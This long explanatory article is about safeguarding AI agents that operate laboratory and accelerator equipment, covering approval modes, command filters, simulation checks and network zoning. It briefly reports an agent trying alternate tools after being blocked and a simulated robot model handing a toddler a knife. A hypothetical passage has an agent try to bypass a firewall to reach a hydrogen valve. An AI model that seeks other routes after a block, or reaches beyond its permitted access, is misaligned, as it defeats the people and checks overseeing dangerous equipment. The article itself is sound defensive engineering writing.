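Treating a model's output as advice protects equipment only as well as people check that advice. A suggestion can still cause harm if a tired operator accepts it without checking. This approach also gives up a lot of automation, since a person must carry out or approve each change.

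The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, where electrons circling in a ring produce X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations, allows its agent to do more. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes this agent, the Accelerator Assistant, which turns a plain-language request into a plan, writes the code and runs it. The control system has more than 230,000 process variables, which are named values such as a magnet's position or a pressure reading. The agent looks up variables in a database of about 10,000 important ones. The database makes the right variable easier to find, but it doesn't define which ones the agent may change.

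By default, the agent's code can only read variables. Code that changes a setting runs in a separate mode, and the Advanced Light Source requires an operator to approve all write access. Osprey, the software underlying the agent, also lets a facility set a permitted range for each variable and list which variables an agent may or may not write to.

In the main demonstration, a physicist asked the agent to move a set of magnets between the smallest and largest gaps used in the previous three days and measure the beam's size along the way. The agent found the variables, wrote the script and ran the measurement. Preparation took minutes instead of several hours, although the measurement still took about an hour. One approval can cover dozens of movements, as with the laser-alignment script in Anthropic's tests.

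*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes short commands that users can type while the software is running to change how much approval it requires. A facility can also choose fully automatic execution. These options are convenient for harmless analysis. For dangerous equipment, the facility would have to restrict who can change the approval setting, because otherwise a user in a hurry could switch approval off.

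Lightfall, a control platform that researchers are testing at one of the Advanced Light Source's experimental stations, comes closer to letting an agent issue commands freely. Its agent automatically receives a tool for every device, control panel and scan procedure registered in the software, so it can use newly added devices without further setup (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, *Lightfall*, 2026). In the sputtering laboratory, by contrast, the agent's tools are fixed when somebody issues its key. Lightfall's approach saves work, but somebody has to remember to exclude hazardous devices.

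In Lightfall, an agent working for a member of staff can set devices directly, but one working for a visiting user lacks the tools to do so. The agent must also ask a yes-or-no question before it moves a motor farther than a chosen distance or aborts and resets a scan. Distance is a rough measure of danger, because a short move can drive a detector into a sample, while a long one through empty space may be harmless.

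Pandolfi and colleagues place the agent and its tools outside the "equipment- or personnel-safety envelope". Controllers with motion limits, and independent safety systems for radiation and enclosure access, must refuse unsafe commands from either a person or an agent. The confirmation questions reduce mistakes and leave a record, but safety is not supposed to depend on them. This is reasonable at a facility that already has such safety systems, but a small laboratory that copied only the software would lack the protections the design relies on.

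Two small incidents in the tests were also warnings. When a scientist asked for a panel to move samples between two chambers, the agent connected one of the controls to the wrong motor without flagging any doubt, and the scientist spotted the error. The software also blocked the agent from renaming a label, and the agent tried two other tools, which the software blocked as well, before it paused to ask the user. Renaming a label is harmless, but looking for another way to move a motor after being blocked might not be. Pandolfi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a policy, tested against hostile requests, for when the agent may act unattended.

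The Advanced Photon Source, a similar X-ray facility near Chicago, has published advice that falls between these designs. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) tell developers not to rely on the agent to enforce physical safety. They recommend tools that perform a whole task. An agent that needs an image should call one tool with the location and step size, instead of moving motors, opening a shutter and reading a detector in separate calls. The tool's author can then make sure the shutter opens only at the right moment. Direct access to individual devices remains available for setup and diagnosis, as a deliberate exception.

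Du and colleagues add conditions for any agent that moves equipment. The agent must have exclusive control while it works, so that no other program commands the same motor. An operator must be able to override it immediately. It may issue only approved types of command, at a limited rate.

### Does withholding equipment defeat the purpose?

People build automated laboratories so that experiments can run without them. One objection to restricting an agent's commands is that making it wait for a chemist to open a valve defeats this purpose. QuEra's overnight waits for approval show that the problem is real.

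Results from order-based laboratories suggest that the objection is too broad. In Toronto, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. During that time, it submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results without direct access to the instrument. The sputtering agent's first two scored mirrors had layer pairs about 20% too thick. It worked out a correction from the measurements and, using only recipes, got its next two mirrors to within 2.26% and 0.79% of the target.

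OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science. An agent that can only submit an order form keeps most of the benefit of faster iteration, because it can still read a result and choose the next experiment without waiting for a person. It can't control how the machines carry out the experiment, but that may matter little if the existing procedure works.

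Narrow access can improve an agent's work, which can justify the restriction even without a safety argument. Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing robot protocols so that it would focus on biology instead of debugging. Du and colleagues prefer whole-task tools partly because agents perform worse and less predictably when choosing among many low-level ones.

The objection is stronger when something goes wrong or the work is new. The sputtering agent couldn't command the equipment directly, so it had to write short test recipes to diagnose faults. People switched the control software to remote mode, released a valve that one run had left nearly closed, and set the current of the ion source used to clean the glass. On the jammed microscope, the agent needed the operator to raise the motor's voltage. An order format also takes work to build. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol in advance,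 and a group that changes its apparatus each week might spend more time on the format than the agent saves.

None of these projects ran the same experiments at two levels of access, so nobody can measure how much the restrictions limited the work. The demonstrations also left a lot of physical work to people. Researchers in Toronto prepared all the reactions by hand, and Ginkgo's staff loaded the reagents. Longer runs that include making and moving samples might need broader permissions.

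A laboratory can restrict an agent with far fewer drawbacks if it decides access separately for each device. In the example laboratory, the agent could have free use of the plate reader, where a bad command spoils a measurement. It could set the reactor's temperature within a range suited to the solvent, and order the robot arm to make named transfers but not choose the arm's path. It could read the pressure in the hydrogen line, but a person would open the supply before a run. This would take a chemist a few minutes on days when the laboratory uses hydrogen, and the rest of the equipment could still run overnight.

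## What can check an agent's command before a device obeys it?

Suppose the example laboratory lets its agent set the reactor anywhere from 20 to 90 °C. Something other than the agent must enforce that range. A command check is software outside the agent that allows or refuses each command before it reaches a device. The tiers in the sputtering laboratory did part of this by controlling which kinds of command the agent could send. A check can also examine the values in a command and the state of the equipment.

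Published checks are good at enforcing written limits on listed devices, but much worse at catching hazards created by a combination of permitted commands.

### The trapped-ion filter

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Duanyang Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes one of the best-tested checks. The check protects an experiment at Duke University that uses electric fields to hold charged atoms (ions) in a vacuum and lasers to control them. GPT-5 only filled in an order form at Ginkgo, but the Duke agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own control code, so the check has to handle programs that nobody has seen before.

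The agent can connect only to a filter, a program between the agent and the server that operates the equipment. The filter passes on a call only if the call has an authorisation token, a digital permit for one call with exactly those contents. If the agent changes its script, it needs a new token, and a token from the automatic check works only once.

When the agent submits a script, the filter decides whether to issue a token in five steps:

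1. It scans the code for recognisable misuse, such as commands aimed at the computer and not at the experiment.
2. It runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer, where software models replace the real devices. The simulator lists every operation the script would perform.
3. It compares each operation with the limits an operator has set for that particular device, such as a maximum voltage or a range of frequencies.
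4. If every operation is within its limits, the filter issues a token and the script runs on the real equipment. If any operation exceeds a limit, the filter blocks the whole script.
5. If the filter cannot reach a verdict, for example because the simulator is offline, it blocks the script and refers it to a person.

The filter also stores the scripts it has approved, so an identical script gets a new token without another simulation. This saves time during routine work, but a stored approval does not expire when an operator lowers a limit, so the operator also has to delete the approval.

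The example laboratory could follow the same procedure if somebody built a simulator for its equipment. Suppose the operator has declared two devices, the heater, with a range of 20 to 90 °C, and the stirrer, with a maximum of 600 revolutions per minute (rpm). Under the published design, three scripts from the agent would have different results.

| Script | What the simulation shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
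| Heat to 80 °C and stir at 400 rpm for two hours | Both settings are within their limits | The filter issues a token and the script runs |
| Heat to 80 °C for two hours, then to 95 °C for ten minutes | The last setting is 5 °C too high | The filter blocks the script |
| Heat to 80 °C and start a newly installed pump | Nobody has declared the pump or set limits for it | The filter blocks the script and refers it to a person |

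The second script never warms the reactor, because the filter checks the whole script before any of it runs. If the filter checked each command as it arrived, it would allow two hours of heating and then block the last step, which could leave a half-finished reaction in the vessel. In the third case, the operator could approve that one script or add the pump, with its own limits, to the list.

### Equipment the agent may not use

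The team withheld two hazardous devices from the agent. One is a gas doser, a valve that lets a controlled flow of oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The control system can operate the doser, so doser commands appear in the simulation, but the operator has marked them as denied. Any script that uses the doser fails, whatever the setting. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it, so the filter never receives oven commands.

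The doser stays shut only as long as the filter works and nobody changes its configuration. The agent can't control the oven unless somebody connects the oven's power supply to a computer the agent can use. Checking for that connection is easier than checking the filter, because a person can follow the cable.

Other sensitive actions require a token from a person. These include switching off the trap's radio-frequency supply, which loses every ion in the trap, and sending any command to an external waveform generator, because the simulator doesn't model it. A person can issue a token that covers repeated use and carries over to later sessions. The operator then doesn't have to approve the same harmless command repeatedly, but someone must remember to revoke the token when the work ends.

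### How well the filter worked

The builders tested the filter at the University of Maryland, on the live control hardware of a second trapped-ion experiment but without any signal from ions. They ran 1,932 scripts, some written by hand and some by a language model, and about 250 tests of internal functions such as token handling. The scripts included 631 realistic calibration scripts, to check whether the filter would interfere with normal work. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, from QLab, the Maryland laboratory that took part, nevertheless describes the scripts as adversarial.

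The filter approved all 631. It refused every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, including actions that exceeded it only after many small steps added up. The testers could not use a token twice, transfer an approval to a modified script, or erase the record.

The absence of false rejections matters for safety as well as convenience. Staff at the Berlinguette Lab stopped using their safety sensors partly because of the risk of false alarms, and lab staff might also stop using a filter that often blocked safe experiments.

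The remaining gaps are devices the operator has not declared, differences between the simulator and the real equipment, and forbidden operations that the code scan does not recognise. The first gap contradicts the paper's description of the design, in which the filter blocks undeclared devices and refers them to a person. A laboratory that adopts the software would need to find out which happens on its own installation, and to declare every device in either case.

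Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text, and they do not claim that it would withstand a determined attacker. To strengthen it, they propose replacing the code scan that bans listed operations with one that accepts only listed operations. The new scan would reject some legitimate code because it uses unlisted operations, and somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

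With the filter in place, the agent could still do useful work. At Duke, it built a complete set of calibration experiments from short requests. When the operator wanted one cooling step to be faster, the agent rewrote it to take 19 milliseconds instead of about 80. A laboratory may therefore be able to let an agent write programs without letting it decide which ones run.

But the filter, like most published safeguards for agents, protects the apparatus. A laser power that is harmless to an ion trap could still injure an eye, so a laboratory would need limits chosen to protect its staff.

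### Fixed rules and language models as judges

The filter makes its decisions without a language model. A second model could review the agent's commands instead, and it might detect a hazard that nobody had thought to write a rule about. There are still good reasons to prefer a fixed rule for the final decision.

Models can lose track of safety when they move from text to physical situations. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always safe in the written version. With the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figure is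 not a rate to expect in real use. The models were also controlling the robot rather than checking another agent's commands, but a model doing the checking would face much the same difficulty, since it too would have to work out from text or images what a command will do to real equipment.

A judge model may also make the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent concludes from an old data sheet that 95 °C is safe, a judge that reads the same data sheet may agree. A rule that rejects any temperature above 90 °C would still block the command, because it doesn't rely on the data sheet.

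Fixed rules are also easier to test than a language model. The trapped-ion filter gives the same answer whenever it receives the same script under the same limits, so its test results still apply later. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its vendor may replace it with a new version.

Wang and colleagues also credit this design with the absence of false rejections. That seems too strong, because a fixed rule applies a wrong limit as consistently as a right one. If the operator had set a limit too low, the filter would have rejected the same safe script every time, and if the limit had been too high, it would have kept approving the same dangerous one.

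Their paper suggests adding a language model later to flag hazards that numerical limits do not cover. This seems a better use of a model than letting it decide alone whether a command is safe. If the model can only flag hazards, the numerical limits still apply when it misses one.

*Safe-SDL*, the proposed framework for self-driving laboratories, also takes the final decision away from the planning model and gives it to a "Safety Kernel", a program small enough for engineers to verify mathematically. They would write a requirement in a formal language, such as "whenever an obstacle is within a certain distance, the robot stops within a certain time", and a tool would then search every sequence of inputs for one that breaks it. The proof covers only the situations in the engineers' model, so if they leave out a second robot arm, it does not cover collisions with that arm.

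### Rehearsing commands in simulation

A simulation can detect that a robot's tool is too wide for a container, which a numerical limit cannot do. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes a simulation that Google researchers built for a laboratory that moves liquids. It uses a continuously updated model of the equipment, including the volume in each container and the position of each lid. Before running each block of commands, the software tries it on a copy of the model.

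In one case, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The failed attempt used a little computing time, but on a real device it would have driven the tips into the trough's edge. The agent then switched to seven tips, which span 63.0 mm.

The same paper also shows what this kind of simulation misses. The agent diluted coloured dyes in eleven steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. The commands passed the simulation, but the measurements were wrong. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator who watched the video found that the pipette tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled. As a result, each step carried over about 68 to 70% of the dye instead of 50%.

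If an error of that size compounded through all eleven steps, the last well would contain about 35 times as much dye as planned. The simulator tracked volumes and positions but did not model dye settling in a well. With dye, the result is only a bad graph, but if a reagent gave off heat, a vessel could hold a much stronger mixture than the software's records showed, and every later check would rely on those records.

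The Google system also applies rules about which chemicals are compatible. Its three case studies used only dye and water, so they provide no evidence about how well those rules work.

*Safe-SDL* proposes using more detailed simulations for more dangerous operations. Simple models that run in under a second would cover routine operations, while new materials or extreme conditions would require slower models with more detailed physics. This is sensible, but the software must first recognise that an operation is unusual. *Safe-SDL* also describes an AI-directed synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument could not tell the two apart, so the system continued with the wrong material. The experiment failed and nobody was injured, but a simulation of the remaining steps would have started from the wrong chemical.

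Scripts that react to measurements are also difficult to check, because a simulator has no real sample to measure and its readings have to be made up. The trapped-ion simulator always returns a reading of no light from the ion, so it follows only one path through a script. A script that acts on each of ten yes-or-no measurements has 1,024 possible paths. The filter is therefore meant to automatically approve only scripts whose operations do not depend on measurements made during the run. The agent can still study the results afterwards and write a different script.

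This restriction excludes some very good programs. In QuEra's trial of MHS, Claude rewrote a script that returns a laser to its correct frequency. According to noze, the original followed a fixed sequence and worked 58% of the time. Claude's version uses instrument readings to determine what to adjust, and it succeeded in 695 of 700 trials with no agent involved. The trapped-ion filter is not designed to approve a script like that automatically. But people can read and test such a script at length before anybody uses it, which they cannot do with decisions an agent makes during a run.

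### Checking that the laboratory is ready

Carnegie Mellon's trial of MHS tested whether software would detect when the laboratory was not in a fit state to carry out a command. The setup combined a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Anthropic says the system ran a series of dilution experiments about three times faster than before. The researchers wrote the drivers and coordinating software in about eight hours, even though the plate reader had only on-screen controls.

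They then created the six faults described earlier, from a missing plate to an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. In every case, the command itself could have been normal. For example, "Move the plate to the reader" is safe when the reader is empty but not when it is busy. A list of permitted values would not catch this problem, because no value in the command is wrong.

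The camera itself cannot hurt anybody, but the system stopped when it was disconnected because the software might be unable to locate a plate without it. A less careful design might have continued with the last image it received.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. noze, which drew on the pilot laboratories' own accounts, calls it the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the trials and notes that six faults are a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, a system that missed nearly 40% of faults would have about a 5% chance of catching all six. noze does not report whether the researchers repeated any of the faults, or whether the checks also blocked sound commands. The MHS specification was still unpublished at the end of August 2026, so outsiders could not examine how it enforces its limits.

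The six faults were also present before the movement began. Protecting someone who reaches into the arm's path two seconds after the check has passed requires equipment that keeps monitoring while the arm moves.

### When permitted commands are dangerous together

Two lasers that are each within their power limit can still be too strong together when they feed the same beam. The trapped-ion filter can enforce a limit on their combined power, but only if an operator has thought to enter one. With 20 devices there are 190 pairs to consider, and some hazards involve three or more.

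Commands that are each permitted can also be dangerous in sequence. In the example laboratory, the agent is allowed to heat the reactor to 80 °C and to have the robot arm open a port to take a sample. If the arm opens the port while the reactor is hot and under pressure, flammable vapour escapes into the room. The two commands could come from different scripts, hours apart. The trapped-ion filter checks each script only by its own commands, and treats a setting left over from an earlier run as already reviewed. This may be reasonable for laser settings, but it would be risky for a reactor, because neither script looks dangerous on its own.

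An action can also be hazardous because of its speed. *Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. A simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, so the system rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts. Both plans use the same amount of catalyst, so a limit on the amount would have allowed both.

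*Safe-SDL* proposes handling such cases by setting boundaries on the state of the whole laboratory. That state includes temperatures, pressures, positions, the location of materials and the progress of each procedure. Each boundary is a rule, and the laboratory is in its permitted region only when it satisfies every rule at once. For the example reactor, one rule might keep the temperature at or below 90 °C, and another might keep the port closed whenever the temperature is above 40 °C.

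A second part of the proposal, called a control barrier function, slows the equipment down as it approaches a boundary. For the reactor, the safety margin is the distance from the maximum temperature, 90 − T. The controller must not let that margin shrink faster than a chosen fraction of its current size:

rate of temperature rise ≤ γ × (90 − T)

If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by 4 °C a minute at 50 °C, by 1 °C a minute at 80 °C, and not at all at 90 °C. If the agent requests a heater power that would warm the reactor by 3 °C a minute at 80 °C, the controller reduces the power just enough to bring the rate down to 1 °C a minute. This keeps as much of the agent's plan as the boundary allows, rather than refusing the command outright. A larger γ would let the reactor approach the limit faster and leave less time to correct a mistake.

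The third part is modeled on database transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect. The system would record the agent's request, lock the equipment so that no other program can use it, simulate the change, test the result against the boundaries, carry it out, and confirm that the laboratory ended up in the expected condition. The simulation has to cover the whole course of the change, because a reaction can pass through a dangerous temperature on its way to a safe one. If a step fails, the system would stop and roll back the change. This is harder in a laboratory than in a database, where software can restore a deleted record, because no command can separate two chemicals that have already reacted.

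Most of this remains a proposal. As evidence, *Safe-SDL* cites benchmarks of language models and describes other groups' laboratory systems, including UniLabOS, a software platform for automated laboratories, but it does not report a test of all three parts working together. It calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or the laboratory. It also says that incidents at existing self-driving laboratories have included robot collisions, mistaken materials and overheating caused by conditions an AI had recommended, but it gives no places or dates. The trapped-ion tests and the Carnegie Mellon trial covered narrower checks but used real control equipment.

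The barrier calculation also needs a working thermometer, a good model of how the reactor heats up, and controls strong enough to keep the temperature within bounds. A reaction that produces its own heat can overwhelm those controls. If the temperature keeps rising with the heater off and the cooling at its limit, no command can bring it down, and neither can refusing the agent's next request. The laboratory then depends on equipment that works without a command from the control system, such as a pressure relief valve.

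## How does dividing the network into zones keep an agent away from controllers?

The trapped-ion filter at Duke works only because the agent cannot bypass it. Engineers prevent such bypasses through segmentation, which divides a network so that computers in one part can reach another only by permitted routes.

### Zones, firewalls and the buffer network

ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, describes a divided network as zones connected by conduits. A zone is a group of devices with the same security needs, and a conduit is a controlled route between two zones. Zones don't have to match the levels of the Purdue model. In the example laboratory, the plate reader and the hydrogen valve are both close to the physical process, but the valve can do far more harm, so it belongs in a zone of its own.

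Each conduit usually has a firewall, which allows or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels. Under such rules, an office computer at Level 4 cannot directly contact anything at Levels 2, 1 or 0.

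*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies, recommends that the filters on individual devices refuse all traffic by default and allow only what somebody has explicitly authorised. This suits agents well, because nobody can list in advance every connection an agent might try. A newly installed pump, for example, stays out of reach until somebody adds it to the list of permitted connections, whereas a list of forbidden connections would leave it reachable until somebody thought to forbid it.

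Firewalls also differ in how much of a message they examine. The simplest rules check only a message's source, destination and port number, and NCSC treats this as the minimum between zones. A firewall with deep packet inspection also reads the command inside the message, so it can allow a request to read the reactor's temperature but block a request to change it. The firewall must decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, so anyone who takes over the firewall may be able to read or alter the commands.

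NIST recommends placing a buffer network, usually called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, between the office network and the control network. All traffic between the two networks has to go through services in the buffer. One of these services can hold a copy of the laboratory's measurements. NCSC suggests sending the copy out by one-way transfer, so that office programs can query it without contacting the control network.

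NCSC also recommends that every connection start from inside the control network. A computer that waits for incoming connections has to keep a port open, and any machine that can reach the port can try to use it. In the example laboratory, the scheduler could instead check the buffer for new orders every few seconds. NIST warns that outbound connections are also a significant risk if nobody manages them, and suggests making their rules as strict as the inbound ones. A laboratory can follow both recommendations by letting the scheduler connect only to one named service in the buffer. However, a harmful order can still come back over a connection that the scheduler opened.

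People sometimes need remote access too, like the graduate students who log in from home when a rack jams at the A-Lab. A jump host is a well-protected computer that people must log in to first, and it relays their connection to the equipment. The laboratory then has one remote entrance to monitor instead of one for each instrument. NCSC recommends requiring more than a password for such access and opening the connection only when somebody needs it.

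A one-way gateway, or data diode, gives stronger protection than a firewall rule because its hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, one side has a light source and the other has only a light detector, so a mistake in the settings cannot open it in both directions, as it can with a firewall. NIST gives the example of a gateway between Levels 2 and 3, which may protect the controllers and devices below it from a security incident higher up.

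NCSC says that a diode controls only the direction of the data and does not check what the data contain. It also advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and joining them with software, because this recreates a two-way connection. A laboratory can therefore put a diode on the hydrogen supply if its agent only needs to read the pressure, but not in front of the reactor if the agent has to change the temperature.

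### What nine agencies advise about AI in control networks

The most detailed official advice on connecting AI to this kind of equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. It is voluntary guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

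The guidance sorts uses of AI by Purdue level. Predictive machine-learning models typically work at Levels 0 to 3. For example, a small model on a PLC might detect unusual behaviour, and a larger one might predict when a machine will need maintenance. Language models typically work at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. This division describes usual practice and doesn't forbid other arrangements.

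The guidance is much firmer on safety, by which it always means physical safety. Because language models can make up plausible but false information, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". In the example laboratory, the agent should therefore not decide whether a gas alarm is false or whether somebody can safely reach past the robot arm. The quoted sentence does not clearly rule out an agent choosing 80 °C to improve the yield, but a choice made for chemical reasons can also affect safety, since a hotter reactor brings the solvent closer to boiling.

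CISA and its partners prefer systems in which the control network pushes data out to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. If data must reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers and holding areas that record what passes through. They want to stop the AI system from becoming a permanent route for an attacker.

The agencies also tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. A problem can grow before an operator notices it. If an AI system changes the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes in the equipment's state as points where a person can intervene. If the system only gives advice, staff can review that advice through their normal procedure for approving changes.

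Any process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and operators should decide beforehand how poor the AI's results must be before it switches back. The agencies also want staff trained to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own senses, since people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails.

The example reactor already has some ordinary automation, because its controller keeps holding 80 °C if the agent crashes. Holding that temperature isn't necessarily safe, because nobody is then deciding when the reaction should end. NIST recommends defining in advance how far equipment may continue operating after it loses its network connection. The laboratory could have the reactor finish its current two-hour run and then cool down, provided that cooling is safe for that reaction.

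### Why a laboratory agent breaks the pattern

To illustrate its advice, CISA describes a fictional AI system that predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system reads generator data sent out of the control network and sends back only maintenance recommendations to people, who do the repairs. The only risk CISA gives for a wrong prediction is that somebody replaces equipment too early.

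A self-driving laboratory also sends commands back to its equipment. The agent reads the yield, chooses a new temperature and sends it to the controller, perhaps many times a night. A network that only sends data out has no route for that setting. NCSC likewise advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems observe equipment without directly controlling it. An agent in the office network that sets a heater's temperature acts as both an analytics system and a control system.

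The laboratory could follow the advice strictly by having a person enter every setting. Fermilab does something close to this by treating language models' output as suggestions, but the example laboratory couldn't run overnight that way. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep pushing its data out and add one narrow route for orders, through the buffer and the command check. The agencies advise operators to limit unattended control, not to ban it, which leaves room for this option. But their advice doesn't describe a language model that sets laboratory equipment all night, so the laboratory would have to work out many of the details itself.

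The route seems reasonable for a heater with a well-chosen range and an independent cut-out, but it is much harder to justify for a hydrogen valve. A litre of solvent endangers the public less than a failed power station does, but the people it does endanger may be standing right beside the reactor.

NIST may issue more specific guidance. In January 2026, its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of its OT guide and proposed new or expanded advice on several technologies, including AI.

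### Zones for the example laboratory

Applied to the example laboratory, the published principles could produce these zones:

| Zone | What is in it | Permitted routes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | The language model on its vendor's servers; manufacturers' engineers | The model exchanges text with the agent's program in the office zone. Engineers can log in to the jump host at agreed times |
| Office (Levels 4 and 5) | Laptops, electronic notebooks, the program that runs the agent | The agent's program sends orders to the buffer and reads results there |
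| Buffer | Order service, copy of the results, jump host | The office and supervision zones can connect to it. The jump host can connect to supervision only while a person has enabled it |
| Supervision (Level 3) | Scheduler, command check, database of experiments | The scheduler collects orders from the buffer, copies results to it, and sends checked commands to the handling and reactor zones |
| Handling (Levels 0 to 2) | Robot arm, plate reader and their PCs | The scheduler can request named transfers and measurements. Readings go back to supervision |
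| Reactor (Levels 0 to 2) | Instrument PC, temperature controller, heater, stirrer | The scheduler can set the temperature and stirring speed. Readings go back to supervision |
| Hydrogen (Levels 0 to 2) | PLC, valve, pressure sensor | Pressure readings go to supervision through a one-way gateway. A chemist operates the valve from a panel beside it |
| Safety | The heater's separate cut-out and other safety equipment | No commands enter from any other zone |

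The firewalls refuse any connection that is not in the table. Suppose the agent orders a two-hour run at 80 °C with the stirrer at 400 rpm:

1. The agent's program sends the order from the office zone to the order service in the buffer. The firewall has a rule for this route and lets the order through.
2. The scheduler, which regularly asks the order service for new work, collects the order.
3. Software in the supervision zone confirms that the order has the expected structure, a test that NCSC recommends at boundaries of this kind. The command check then confirms that both settings are within their limits.
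4. The scheduler sends the two settings to the reactor's instrument PC. Another firewall lets them through because they come from the scheduler and are of a permitted type.
5. The controller heats the reactor. Its readings go back to the supervision zone, the scheduler copies them to the buffer, and the agent reads the copy.

Suppose the hydrogen pressure is low and the agent decides to open the valve further. It finds the PLC's network address in an old equipment list and writes code to connect to it from the office zone. No rule permits that route, so the firewall blocks the connection and records the attempt. The agent then submits the change as an order, but the order form has no field for the valve, and the order service rejects it. Even if a programming error let the order reach the scheduler, the one-way gateway cannot carry a command into the hydrogen zone. The agent can still report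 the low pressure and ask a chemist to adjust the valve.

A blocked connection can look like an ordinary network fault, so the agent might keep retrying or look for another route, as Lightfall's agent did. For this reason, someone at the laboratory should get an alert when the agent tries to contact the hydrogen zone. CISA also recommends recording an AI system's actions under its own identity, which would show whether the agent or a chemist made the attempt.

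Zones also make it easier to disconnect an agent while still monitoring the equipment. NCSC notes that a site with an undivided network has little choice but to cut all its outside connections. The example laboratory could instead close the route for orders and keep receiving readings from the reactor.

### Harmful commands on permitted routes

The firewall in front of the reactor can confirm that a temperature setting comes from the scheduler. It can't detect that somebody has filled the reactor with a different solvent since yesterday, so it will pass a setting that the new solvent makes dangerous. Firewalls that examine values help a little more, and NCSC recommends checking that messages are within acceptable bounds, including directly in front of a PLC. But such a firewall is acting as a command check, and it misses the same dangers as any other check on values.

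Dividing the laboratory into more zones can make some hazards harder to detect at the boundaries. Heating the reactor and opening its port are dangerous together, but the heating command goes to the reactor zone and the robot's command goes to the handling zone, so neither firewall handles both. Only the supervision zone has the information to block the combination, and it needs a rule to do so.

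Firewalls between zones also don't filter traffic within a zone. In the quantum-spin experiment, the agent ran on the instrument PC, so a firewall in front of that PC would not have filtered its commands to the apparatus. The usual remedy is microsegmentation, which applies separate rules to individual devices or even individual values. NCSC gives the example of a sensor that can communicate only with its own controller. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes separate read and write permissions for single data points inside a PLC. Such permissions could let a program read the hydrogen valve's position but not change it.

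Older equipment may not support such fine rules. NIST notes that many sensors and actuators at Level 0 cannot prove their identity, so a false reading could pass for a real one. It suggests that organisations consider separately monitoring the signals from their most critical processes. In the example laboratory, a falsely low temperature reading could lead the agent to order more heat over a permitted network route.

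### Trusted CI's study of research facilities

Research facilities have trouble keeping their network zones separate. Trusted CI, a cybersecurity centre funded by the US National Science Foundation, examined this at four large facilities: a neutrino observatory, a group of astronomical observatories, a network of ocean instruments and a fleet of research ships. *Findings of the 2022 Trusted CI Study* (Adams, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) reports that all four used firewalls and segmentation to protect their physical equipment.

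However, the facilities relied heavily on isolation and had too little other protection. Staff had to reconnect isolated equipment for updates, and some vendors required periodic connections to update systems or collect usage data. Some equipment was isolated by an on-off switch, which somebody could easily leave on. Other equipment depended on router settings that were meant to allow only outgoing traffic, but a mistake could allow traffic both ways. The facilities had no standard procedure for isolating equipment or checking that it was still isolated.

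Adams and colleagues found that the facilities took physical safety extremely seriously and also cared about the security of their office computers. Problems often arose between these two areas. The people who operated the equipment and the people responsible for computer security worked in separate parts of the organisation and sometimes hardly talked to each other. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody at the facilities would have called themselves an expert in OT security. When asked what one thing they would change, all the facilities wanted at least one full-time cybersecurity employee.

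The equipment's age adds to the difficulty. Devices often stay in service for 15 to 30 years, and facilities seldom required security when they bought them. Trusted CI's *Roadmap for Securing Operational Technology in NSF Scientific Research* (2022) therefore separates actions that a facility could take within a year or two from those that may have to wait until it next renews its equipment. Trusted CI began pilot projects with maritime and polar facilities in early 2023, according to its *Secure By Design*.

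The interviews covered only four facilities and took place before language-model agents were operating laboratory equipment. Telescopes and ships also differ from a chemistry laboratory. But a university research group is unlikely to have more security staff than a national observatory, so it could easily have the same problems.

### How zones wear down in a laboratory

A single cable can join two zones. Suppose the reactor's instrument PC is connected only to the control network, and somebody also connects it to the office network so that it can save results to a shared drive. Anyone who can log in to the PC from the office network can now reach the controller without passing through the buffer or the command check.

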